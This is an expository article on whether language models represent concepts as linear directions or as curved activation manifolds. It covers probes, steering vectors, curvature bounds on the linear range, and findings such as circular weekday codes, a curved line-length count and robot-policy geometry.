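# Local linearity of concepts on curved activation manifolds

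## Activations, concept directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, at each layer of the network for each position in the text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know how activations carry information, such as whether the text is in French, whether a statement is true, or which day of the week somebody mentioned. An activation with *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space. The most common view is that each concept has its own direction in this space, and that an activation further along the direction carries more of the concept. A competing view is that many concepts trace curves or surfaces, which a direction matches only over a short stretch. Such concepts are *locally linear*, meaning that they look straight from close up.

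### How a transformer carries an activation to its output

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. In LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta that comes up again below, this vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ does this:

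$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running vector $h$ is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel that every layer reads from and adds to. The activation after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

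Each added term in that sum depends nonlinearly on the activation. A standard MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Attention also starts by multiplying $h$ by matrices, then applies nonlinear operations to the products. (The network also rescales activations between steps, which these equations leave out.) Both parts of a layer therefore apply a linear map to the activation before anything nonlinear, and much of the case for directions rests on this.

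After the last layer the model needs a score for every token that could come next. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write $\lambda(x)$ for the final activation on a text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ for a fixed vector that belongs to the token $y$. The score is their inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities,

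$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big).$$

### Reading a concept from an activation and changing it

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a concept from activations. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe takes the inner product $w^\top h$ of the activation $h$ with a learned vector $w$, called a *readout direction*, and adds a constant. The result is an estimate of the concept's value or, once mapped to a number between 0 and 1, a probability.

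Researchers can also get a vector without any training. They average the activations from texts that have the concept, average those from texts that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, called the *difference of means*, often serves as a *steering vector*, a vector $v$ that researchers add to an activation to change what the model does. They replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where the number $\alpha$ is the *steering coefficient*, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

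For example, an invented model has only two numbers per activation and uses them to represent how much a text is about cats and how happy its tone is. One unit of "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation, and one unit of "happy" adds (1, 1).

| Text | Cat | Happy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, about a cat | 2 | 3 | (5, 3) |
| Happy, no cat | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) |
| Neutral, about a cat | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) |
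| Neutral, no cat | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The inner product of the top row's activation with (0, 1) gives the happiness of the text, 0×5 + 1×3 = 3. The inner product with (1, −1) gives the value for "cat", 5 − 3 = 2. Both readouts are correct for all four texts. The two happy texts have a mean activation of (4, 3) and the two neutral ones (1, 0), so the difference of means is (3, 3), three times the model's vector for "happy", (1, 1). Adding three times that vector to the activation of the neutral text about a cat moves it from (2, 0) to (5, 3), which is the activation of the happy text about a cat.

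The vector used to read a concept can differ from the vector used to write it. Steering the same neutral text with the readout direction instead gives (2, 0) + 3×(0, 1) = (2, 3). The happiness reading is 3, as intended, but the cat reading falls from 2 to −1. For this reason, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), which supplies the cat-and-happy pair, separates the assumption of linear representation (a concept contributes a fixed vector) from that of linear accessibility (an inner product recovers the concept's value).

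A difference of means also captures anything else that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If every happy text in the sample had been about a cat and no neutral text had, the difference would be (5, 3), and adding it would introduce cats as well as happiness. Park and colleagues raise the same concern about probes. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also learn to detect text about men.

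### The hypothesis as its proponents state it

The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the claim its current form. They split it into decomposability (one can describe an activation in terms of features that make sense independently) and linearity (each feature corresponds to a direction). If feature $i$ has the value $x_i$ and the direction $W_i$, the activation is

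$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. Working out whether a sentence is sarcastic, for example, may take many layers of nonlinear computation. Only the step from the features to the activation has to be linear. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions, because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular. Representing features this way is called superposition, and it causes some interference between them.

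The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space, and that these directions keep their meaning across inputs and add together. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) found five papers on Google Scholar that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, and 612 by December 2025. People use the phrase to mean different things. A strong version of the hypothesis covers every concept a network uses, while a weak version covers only some. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept in a counterexample.

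In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk on work with Park and Choe, Veitch (2023) called the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and soon turned from whether it was true to what it meant. Park, Choe and Veitch separate three meanings: differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are parallel (subspace), a linear probe can predict the concept (measurement), or adding a vector changes the concept and nothing else (intervention). They prove that the three coincide under a suitable choice of inner product, for concepts that can be defined by pairs like king and queen.

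They then tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For each, they averaged the differences between paired words, leaving out the pair under test, and checked whether that pair's difference pointed the same way as the average. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up far better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. In a steering example, they added a male-to-female vector, scaled by a coefficient, to the model's representation of "Long live the". With a coefficient of 0, the most likely next word was "king". At 0.1 it was "Queen", and from 0.2 upwards it was "queen". At 0.4, "king" had dropped out of the top five.

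How much of this is a discovery about the model? Part of it follows from the softmax formula alone. Dividing one probability by another and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big),$$

so adding $\alpha v$ to $\lambda$ changes this quantity in exact proportion to $\alpha$, whatever vector $v$ one picks. The informative findings are that many word pairs share a direction, and that moving along it leaves unrelated choices, such as "King" against "king", roughly where they were. And all of it concerns the final activation, where nothing stands between the vector and the scores except an inner product and a softmax. Park and colleagues say outright that they do not address intermediate layers, which is where most probing and steering takes place.

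Multiplying every token vector $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every inner product of a token vector with an activation unchanged. The model's predictions stay the same, but the lengths of vectors and the angles between them change. Training therefore does not determine which concepts are perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations count as the same.

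### Why the hypothesis is attractive

If it holds, linear algebra is enough to interpret and control a model, which would be very convenient. There is also an argument from the architecture. A neuron in the next MLP starts by computing $w^\top h$. With $h$ a sum of feature directions, this becomes

$$w^\top h = x_1\,(w^\top W_1) + x_2\,(w^\top W_2) + \dots,$$

and feature 1 pushes the neuron up or down by the same amount per unit, whatever else the text contains. The neuron can pick out a feature in one step. If the network stored the feature nonlinearly it would need several layers to get it back, and Elhage and colleagues judge such storage generally inefficient, though they offer this as an intuition and note that nonlinear representations are possible. They add that a neuron which matches a pattern, firing more strongly the better the match, produces linear features as a matter of course,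 and that fixed directions may help a network generalize beyond the examples it has seen.

The simple tools also often work. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, cites linear probes that recover places and dates from activations, and one that separates true from false statements across a range of topics. Researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning that feature up steered the model's text towards the bridge.

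A probe's success can depend on how one defines the concept. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which might have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear code. Linear probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. Even an accurate probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Showing that requires an intervention, such as adding a vector to the activations and observing the output.

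Some concepts, however, can't be represented by a single direction. Several models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Barez and colleagues weigh the evidence for and against the linear representation hypothesis and call it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Describing where the approximation is good takes a little geometry.

### Curves, tangents, curvature and the Jacobian

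A flat map of a town is accurate even though the Earth is round. If the map were enlarged to full size and kept flat, touching a perfectly smooth Earth at the town centre, it would be about 2 metres above the ground five kilometres away, which nobody using the map would notice. A thousand kilometres away, it would be about 78 kilometres above the ground, so increasing the distance 200 times increases the error about 40,000 times.

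Activations can behave like points on curved ground. If texts differ only in the temperature they mention, their activations trace a curve as the temperature rises. If two quantities vary, the activations trace a surface. This curve or surface is the *activation manifold*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) sampled strings in roughly this way, with each set varying mainly in one concept's value, and obtained shapes that were often curved. The *base point* is where the flat map touches the ground. The *tangent direction* there is the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes by a very small amount. On a surface, the tangent directions together form a flat sheet, like the map. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly defines a tangent vector as an infinitesimal change in meaning.

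*Curvature* is how much the tangent direction turns per unit of distance. Someone walking straight ahead on the Earth tips by about one degree every 111 kilometres, and would tip faster on a smaller planet. For activations, the curvature depends on how one measures distance, because the matrix $A$ above can squash a circle into an ellipse. But $A$ cannot turn a circle into a straight line, so whether a curve bends at all does not depend on how one measures distance.

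A difference of means usually follows a *chord*, the straight line between two points on a curve, rather than a tangent. A straight tunnel between two towns 1,000 kilometres apart would be about 20 kilometres underground at its midpoint. Steering an activation halfway along a chord can likewise move it off the manifold, to a point that ordinary text does not produce.

The activations are only half of the matter, since the later layers can respond to a straight movement in a curved way. The tool for this is the *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives of a later activation or output with respect to an earlier activation. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number, for very small changes. If $f$ stands for the layers in between, then

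$$f(h + \delta) \approx f(h) + J(h)\,\delta.$$

Suppose a later part of the invented cat model multiplies the two entries of the activation. At the neutral cat text, (2, 0), the product is 0 and its Jacobian is (0, 2). For steering with (1, 1) and a coefficient of 0.1, the Jacobian gives an estimated increase of 0.2, close to the actual increase of 2.1 × 0.1 = 0.21. With a coefficient of 3, the estimate is 6, but the actual increase is 5 × 3 = 15. The Jacobian at the new point, (5, 3), is (3, 5), so directions computed there would be different.

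A concept can therefore have a good local readout even if its representation is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that in language models, in numerical settings only, quantities such as the mean of the model's output distribution could be decoded locally even though the underlying activations curved substantially. The rival to the linear representation hypothesis is a generalization from such cases, that a network's features lie on curved manifolds in activation space. On this view, the directions that researchers find are straight approximations to those manifolds, which are accurate near typical activations and less accurate further away.

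## What it means for a concept to be linear only locally

A direction may be accurate near typical activations and less accurate further away. How far it stays accurate depends on whether we consider the step from some property of the input to the activation or the step from the activation to the output. Either step can be linear in a region where the other is nonlinear.

### From concept to activation, and from activation to output

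Call the first step the *encoding map*. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, defines such a map by varying one concept and holding the rest of the input fixed. If the concept has the value $v$, and $c$ stands for everything else about the input, the encoding map gives the average activation

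$$\varphi(v; c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,h \mid \text{concept} = v,\ \text{everything else} = c\,\big].$$

A concept's *realized geometry* consists of the map $\varphi$ and the points it reaches as $v$ varies. A robot gripper that is either open or closed gives two points, while a distance can give a curve. The derivative $\varphi'(v)$ is tangent to the curve at $\varphi(v)$. A concept with several coordinates has one derivative per coordinate, and in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* these derivatives span the tangent space.

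Holding the context fixed matters because averaging over contexts can give a concept a position it has in none of them. For example, if Monday is on one side of a circle in half of all contexts and on the opposite side in the other half, its average position is the centre of the circle.

A derivative also needs a smooth curve, and some concepts don't have one. The seven weekdays are strictly just seven points, so the tangent at Monday depends on the curve we draw through them. Even for concepts that vary continuously, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* treats the mathematical definition of a manifold as a working assumption and calls it an open problem whether real activations satisfy it.

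The second step is the *response map*, $F$, which takes an activation, runs the remaining layers and returns a number, such as the score of one token. Suppose the model scores the token by taking the inner product of its final activation with a vector $u$. Setting aside the rescaling just before the scores, the gradient of $F$ is then $J^\top u$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the final activation with respect to the earlier one. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use an average of this gradient over many texts. For a small change $\delta$ to a single activation,

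$$F(h + \delta) = F(h) + (J^\top u)^\top \delta + O(\|\delta\|^2).$$

The last term means the error shrinks with the square of the step, so halving a small step cuts the error to about a quarter. The vector $J^\top u$ is a readout direction, because its inner product with a small change to the activation gives the change in the score.

A trained probe also gives a readout direction, but for the concept rather than the output. In the robot paper, a concept is *linearly readable* if a linear probe recovers its value to within a stated average error. Researchers choose the probe's weights, whereas the gradient of $F$ depends on the later layers.

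The chain rule joins the two maps. When the concept changes a little, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dv}\,F(\varphi(v)) = \nabla F(\varphi(v))^\top\, \varphi'(v),$$

the inner product of a readout direction and a tangent vector. If the two are perpendicular, a small change in the concept leaves the output alone, however accurately a probe can read it.

In the invented cat-and-happy model, one unit of "happy" adds (1, 1) to the activation of any text, so the encoding map is exactly linear. A later part of the model multiplies the two entries, which is not a linear operation. Adding $\alpha$ units of "happy" to the neutral cat text raises the product by $2\alpha + \alpha^2$, while the linear estimate from the Jacobian is $2\alpha$, so the error reaches a tenth of the estimate at $\alpha = 0.2$. The concept is therefore linear in the activations for coefficients of any size, but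 its effect is close to linear only for small ones.

### A curve that a linear probe reads exactly

The robot paper illustrates the opposite case, a straight readout of a curved concept, with a short example in its appendix. Let a concept with the value $t$ produce the activation

$$\varphi(t) = (t, \cos t, \sin t).$$

As $t$ increases, the activation moves along a helix. Its first entry is $t$, so the readout direction (1, 0, 0) recovers the concept exactly for every $t$. But the activation moves in the direction $\varphi'(t) = (1, -\sin t, \cos t)$, which keeps turning and always makes an angle of 45 degrees with the readout direction.

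Take $t = 0$ as the base point, where the activation is (0, 1, 0). A researcher who wants to raise $t$ by adding a vector has at least three candidates:

- the tangent vector, (1, 0, 1);
- the chord from $t = 0$ to $t = \pi$, which is $(\pi, -2, 0)$ and is what a difference of means between those two values would give;
- the readout direction, (1, 0, 0).

One can scale each of them so that the probe gives exactly the intended value afterwards. The distance between the steered activation and the point of the helix with that value is then:

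| Intended value of $t$ | Tangent | Chord | Readout direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| $\pi$ | 3.72 | 0 | 2 |
| $2\pi$ | 6.28 | 4 | 0 |

The tangent is by far the best choice for small changes and the worst for large ones. The chord is exact only at the base point and its far end. Moving along the readout direction leaves the helix immediately and returns to it after each full turn. An experimenter who tested only full turns would conclude that the readout direction was a perfect steering vector. The probe's readings would not reveal the error, because they match the intended value in every cell of the table.

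The effect of the steered activation on the model's output depends on the response map. If the later layers use only the first entry, all three vectors work, and the readout direction works best per unit of length. If they use the third entry instead, adding the readout direction does not change the output, even though the probe's estimate of $t$ rises.

For one fixed vector to steer the concept everywhere, $\varphi(t + \delta) - \varphi(t)$ would have to be close to that vector times $\delta$ for every $t$ in the relevant range. This describes a straight line on which equal changes in the concept produce equal steps. The robot paper sums up the example by saying that linear readability does not imply linear steerability. The paper reports the same problem in practice for the angle of a robot's wrist, where the direction that advances the rotation depended on the current activation.

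### Reading and writing can differ without any curvature

The directions used to read and write a concept can differ even without curvature. In the cat-and-happy model, the encoding is linear, yet "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and its readout is (1, −1). The −1 cancels the contribution of happiness.

The gap can be much wider than that. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the vector that represents a feature and the vector that reads it can be almost perpendicular, for every feature at once. The construction uses a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors of length 1, $a^*, b^*, c_1, c_2, \dots$. The vector $c_i + \lambda a^*$ represents feature $i$, and $c_i + \lambda b^*$ reads it. Their inner product is close to 1, because the inner product of $c_i$ with itself is 1 and the other terms are nearly zero, so the readout recovers the feature's value. It hardly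 responds to any other feature. But the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is about $1/(1+\lambda^2)$. With $\lambda = 3$, the cosine is about 0.1 and the angle is about 84 degrees.

Both vectors must then be longer, at about 3.2 units each. If neither may be longer than $\gamma$, the cosine between them must be at least roughly $1/\gamma^2$, and at length 1 the two directions coincide. This shows what is possible but leaves open what training produces. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features, learn one vector to detect each feature and another to write it back. If reading and writing are separate jobs, neither vector has to be the feature's true direction, which helps with the puzzle of which one is.

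Measurements in language models also show a wide gap. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied individual activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning into runs in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained 150 linear probes to predict whether the copied activation would lead to the right answer. For each probe, they also computed an *activation pattern*, the direction in which activations tend to move as the probe's output rises. The pattern almost coincided with the difference of means, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the pattern and the probe's weights was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B (an angle of about 73 degrees) and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B (about 77 degrees). These values are still far from chance, since two random vectors with thousands of entries usually have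 a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite an explanation from Haufe and colleagues (2014) that also applies to the cat example, which is that a classifier gives weight to some entries only to cancel noise.

Conversely, a difference of means can be a poor readout. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects activations onto the line through the two class means, which is the chord extended in both directions. In one of its cases, the two classes overlap considerably along that line, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

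Some researchers therefore estimate two directions from the start. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) distinguishes a decoding probe, which predicts a property from the activation, from an encoding probe, which predicts the activation from the property. Neuroscientists have long made the same distinction with brain recordings. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) finds a pair of directions for each concept in image networks. The decoding direction locates the concept in an image, and moving the activation along the encoding direction shows how the network's prediction changes.

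All these angles depend on the choice of coordinates, as do the angles between concepts at the final layer. Murphy and Brostow point out that at earlier layers, too, a change of coordinates preserves only the inner product of a readout direction and a step. For example, shrinking the last two coordinates of the helix by a factor of ten reduces the angle between tangent and readout from 45 degrees to about 6, while the probe reads $t$ exactly as before. A cosine of 0.30 therefore depends on the coordinates the network uses as well as on the concept.

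### How far one can follow a tangent

There is a simple bound on the error from treating a curve as straight. Suppose the tangent direction turns by at most $k$ radians per unit of distance, so that $k$ is the largest curvature on the stretch in question. After a distance $u$ along the curve, the direction of travel differs from the starting tangent by a vector of length at most $ku$. Adding up these differences over a total distance $s$ gives

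$$\text{error} \le \int_0^s k u \, du = \frac{k s^2}{2}.$$

The error is the distance between the end of a straight step of length $s$ and the point reached by following the curve for the same distance. On a circle, $k$ is 1 divided by the radius. For the flat map of the Earth, the bound at 1,000 kilometres almost equals the actual error.

The *linear range* is the distance from a base point within which a straight approximation stays inside a stated error. If the error may be at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the step, then $ks/2 \le \varepsilon$, and every step up to

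$$s = \frac{2\varepsilon}{k}$$

is safe. A curve that bends twice as sharply has half the range. The range has no meaning until somebody states the tolerance, and the bound needs the largest curvature over the whole stretch, which a measurement at the base point alone cannot supply.

The days of the week make a good test case, since several models arrange them in a circle. For simplicity, we assume a perfect circle of radius 1 with the days equally spaced. Neighbouring days are then 51.4 degrees apart, or 0.90 units along the circle. We place Monday at (1, 0), where the tangent direction is (0, 1), and step along that tangent.

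| Intended change | Length of step | Error | Bound | Error as share of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 days | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1 day (Tuesday) | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 44% |
| 2 days (Wednesday) | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 82% |
| 3 days (Thursday) | 2.69 | 2.95 | 3.63 | 110% |

An error of 2.95 is larger than the circle's diameter, which is 2. Seen from the centre, the step meant for Thursday ends 70 degrees round from Monday, where the nearest weekday is still Tuesday. No step of any length along Monday's tangent makes Thursday the nearest, because every point on the tangent is within 90 degrees, or 1.75 days, of Monday.

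If the error must stay under a tenth of the step, the range is 0.2 units, or less than a quarter of a day. No other weekday lies within that range, so the tangent at one weekday is not accurate enough to reach any other. If the same circle represented the days of the year, 0.2 units would cover more than 11 days in each direction, and the tangent would be quite useful. Whether a given curvature is a problem therefore depends on how closely the concept's values are spaced along the curve.

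The chord from Monday to Thursday, which is Thursday's activation minus Monday's, has length 1.95. Adding it to Monday's activation gives exactly Thursday's, but adding half of it gives a point only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. That point is 0.81 from the nearest weekdays, Tuesday and Wednesday, and 1.22 from the furthest, Saturday. The halfway point on the circle is 0.45 from Tuesday and Wednesday and 2 from Saturday. Halving the coefficient therefore destroys much of the information about the day instead of selecting a day in between. Much less is lost on the chord from Monday to Tuesday, whose midpoint is 0.90 from the centre.

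The difference shows up in the ratio of the distance along the curve to the straight-line distance, which is 1.03 from Monday to Tuesday and 1.38 from Monday to Thursday. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses a similar ratio for the personas that language models adopt, measuring the curved distance along the *geodesic*, the shortest path on the manifold. In a two-dimensional projection, the geodesic and the straight line nearly coincided for a pair of personas with a low ratio, but for a pair with a high ratio, the straight line crossed a region with few observed activations.

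*Curveball Steering* (2026) varied curvature and steering strength on synthetic manifolds, and compared ordinary addition with a method that accounts for curvature. The advantage of accounting for curvature grew with curvature and, at a given curvature, with steering strength. Above a curvature of about 8, in the units of that experiment, addition pushed the points so far off the manifold that its performance collapsed. These results are roughly what we would expect from a bound containing both $k$ and $s$.

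How much error is tolerable depends on how widely real activations scatter around their mean. If activations for Tuesday typically lay 0.5 from their mean, a steered activation that missed the mean by 0.39 might look like an ordinary Tuesday activation, whereas one that missed by 2.95 would not look like an activation for any day.

### Three questions that "local" can answer

Calling a concept locally linear may be a claim about how far one can move before leaving the activations that ordinary inputs produce. This is a question about the encoding map, and the curvature bound addresses it. The relevant distance is the steering coefficient times the length of the steering vector, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine it. With a vector of length 5, a curvature of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the coefficient can be at most 0.04.

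They might instead mean how far the response stays proportional to the push, which is a question about the response map. The essay *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* proposes a linear range for this. It expands the model's loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) along the steering direction, and finds the largest push at which the second- and third-order terms stay within a chosen fraction of the first-order term. Write $g$, $q$ and $r$ for the first, second and third derivatives of the loss along the direction, and $\tau$ for the fraction. The range is then the largest $\alpha$ for which

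$$\frac{|q|}{2}\,\alpha + \frac{|r|}{6}\,\alpha^2 \le \tau\,|g|.$$

This formula does not include the activation manifold. A push can stay within the formula's limit and still leave the manifold, or exceed the limit while following a perfectly straight manifold, as happens in the cat-and-happy model because of its product. The formula also leaves out terms beyond third order. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the effects of steering were roughly linear for coefficients between −1 and 1 and tapered off beyond that, but this finding describes the response to steering, not the shape of the manifold.

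The question may also be over which inputs the direction stays the same, which is where the $c$ in $\varphi(v; c)$ matters. Imagine a concept that adds $v$ times (1, 0) to the activation in news reports and $v$ times (0, 1) in poems. Within either kind of text, the encoding is straight however far one moves, but adding the direction found on news reports does not change the concept in poems. On the weekday circle, by contrast, the tangent at Monday might be identical in every text that mentions Monday and still be useful for less than a quarter of a day. The direction also changes with the starting weekday. The chord that carries Monday exactly to Thursday misses Friday by 1.69 when added to Tuesday.

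Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a specified model, layer, feature and dataset. To show how much the dataset can matter, they give an old example from GloVe, a set of word vectors released in 2014. Adding and subtracting these vectors reportedly solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but accuracy fell below 30% on a larger and more varied set.

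## Which concepts lie on curves, and how the curvature is measured

Real weekday circles are less regular than the one in the last section, which was perfectly round with evenly spaced days. Researchers usually find such curves by collecting activations for each value of a concept and running a *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. They then plot the points along the first two or three of these directions, called principal components, to inspect the shape.

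### Cycles: weekdays, months, dates and colours

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argued that language models do not represent every concept along a single line. Of the vectors that sparse autoencoders use to reconstruct activations, they grouped those pointing in similar directions, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups for the small model GPT-2, they found one for weekdays, one for months and one for years of the twentieth century. At layer 7, each set lay in order around a circle. They also found the weekday and month circles in the larger Mistral 7B. They did not know why they had found so few interpretable shapes like these, so we cannot infer from their search how common concepts that lie on curves are.

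To test whether the circles affect a model's output, they wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 correctly, and GPT-2 only 8 and 10, although it has both circles. In the two larger models, they fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to a circle. They then moved the activation at the starting day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the scores of the possible answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

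They also tested points that ordinary prompts do not reach, at distances from the centre of up to twice the circle's radius. From Mistral 7B's answers in the layer 5 tests, they concluded that the angle encodes the day. The model also represents positions between the days. At layer 30, "very early on Tuesday" lies closer to Monday than "very late on Tuesday" does, so the curve is part of the model's representation and not just a line drawn through seven points.

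Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the same Mistral representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions instead of two, and found that the circles weave up and down along the third. They also found loops for colours, in the order of the standard colour wheel, and for the dates of the year. The colour and date loops come from an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector of length 1, so they concern a model's final output and not its intermediate activations.

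### Quantities with two ends: characters in a line and years

A curve is more surprising for a count than for a cycle, because a count doesn't have to return to its start. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a curve when they studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a series of tokens with no lengths attached. Even though this count lies on a curve, a linear probe on the activation after layer 1 predicts it with an R² of 0.985, meaning that the probe accounts for 98.5% of the variance. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that would leave a typical error of about five characters.

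Gurnee and colleagues averaged a language model's layer 2 activations for each count of characters in a line, from 1 to 150, and the 150 averages formed a twisting curve. A straight line would need one principal component, but this curve needs six to capture 95% of its variance. Deleting those six dimensions from the activations made the model much worse at predicting line breaks and had little effect on its other predictions. In one prompt, where the line was 42 characters long, they subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the swap to the six dimensions.

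The same activations can also be described without a curve, using a dictionary of features similar to a sparse autoencoder's. Ten of these features respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Usually two are active at a time, one fading out while the next fades in. Adding up the ten feature vectors, each multiplied by its activity, reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near the vectors. Someone who saw only the features could report ten directions, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, without noticing that they follow one curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as views of the same object, but find the curve simpler because it replaces ten quantities with one. On a local account of directions, each feature is a direction that is valid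 only over a limited range of the count.

In a three-dimensional plot by Modell and colleagues, the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 also form an open curve. The years are in almost perfect order along it, with recent years further apart. Distances along the curve fit a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99 (GPT-2 was released in 2019). On that scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1909, so a push of fixed length covers far fewer years late in the century. Modell and colleagues adopted the logarithm after a plain scale had failed, so it describes the spacing well but did not predict it.

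### Nearly flat spaces, an arc and a corner

Some concepts hardly bend. In MolmoBot, the main robot policy in *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the position of the gripper takes up three dimensions of the activation at layer 20, as one would expect for a position in space. A three-dimensional linear probe reaches an R² of 0.92 in simulated houses that were not in its training data, and adding dimensions does not improve it. When the gripper moves in a straight line through the room, its activation moves in a nearly straight line through the three dimensions. The position of the target object behaves similarly, though with a lower R² of 0.75. However, the probe was trained to read position, so the activations may still bend in the dimensions it leaves out, as the helix did while its first entry rose steadily.

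The network represents the wrist's angle as an open arc, even though angles are cyclical. The joint stops at 172.8 degrees in either direction, and the network receives its angle as a plain number that never wraps round. Sweeping the joint through its full range traces the arc at layer 9 of the part of the network that produces movements. The ends of the arc are far apart, although the wrist positions at those ends differ by only about 14 degrees. We could not have predicted this shape from the concept of an angle alone.

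MolmoBot represents the distance between gripper and target along a path with a corner. One linear probe predicts distances of more than 15 centimetres with an R² of 0.81, and another predicts shorter ones with an R² of 0.70. The cosine between the two probe directions is 0.04, but probe weights are noisy, and even two copies of the same probe, trained on different halves of the data, have a cosine of only about 0.23. Two controls give better evidence that the directions differ. On synthetic activations that store distance along a single direction, the near and far probes were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.95. When 32 directions for far distances were erased from MolmoBot's activations, far distances could no longer be predicted, but the near R² was still 0.71. The activations form an L when plotted along the two probe directions, because each probe's output tracks distance on its own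 side of the corner and barely changes on the other. The split also appears in two other robot policies, on recordings of real robots.

### Why a concept's values would form a curve

One reason concepts lie on curves is that a straight line stores many values poorly. To distinguish 42 characters from 43, a model must keep their activations further apart than the noise. Gurnee and colleagues point out that with 150 counts on a single ray, either the last activation must be far longer than the first or neighbouring activations are too close together. A curve that winds through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while all the activations have similar lengths.

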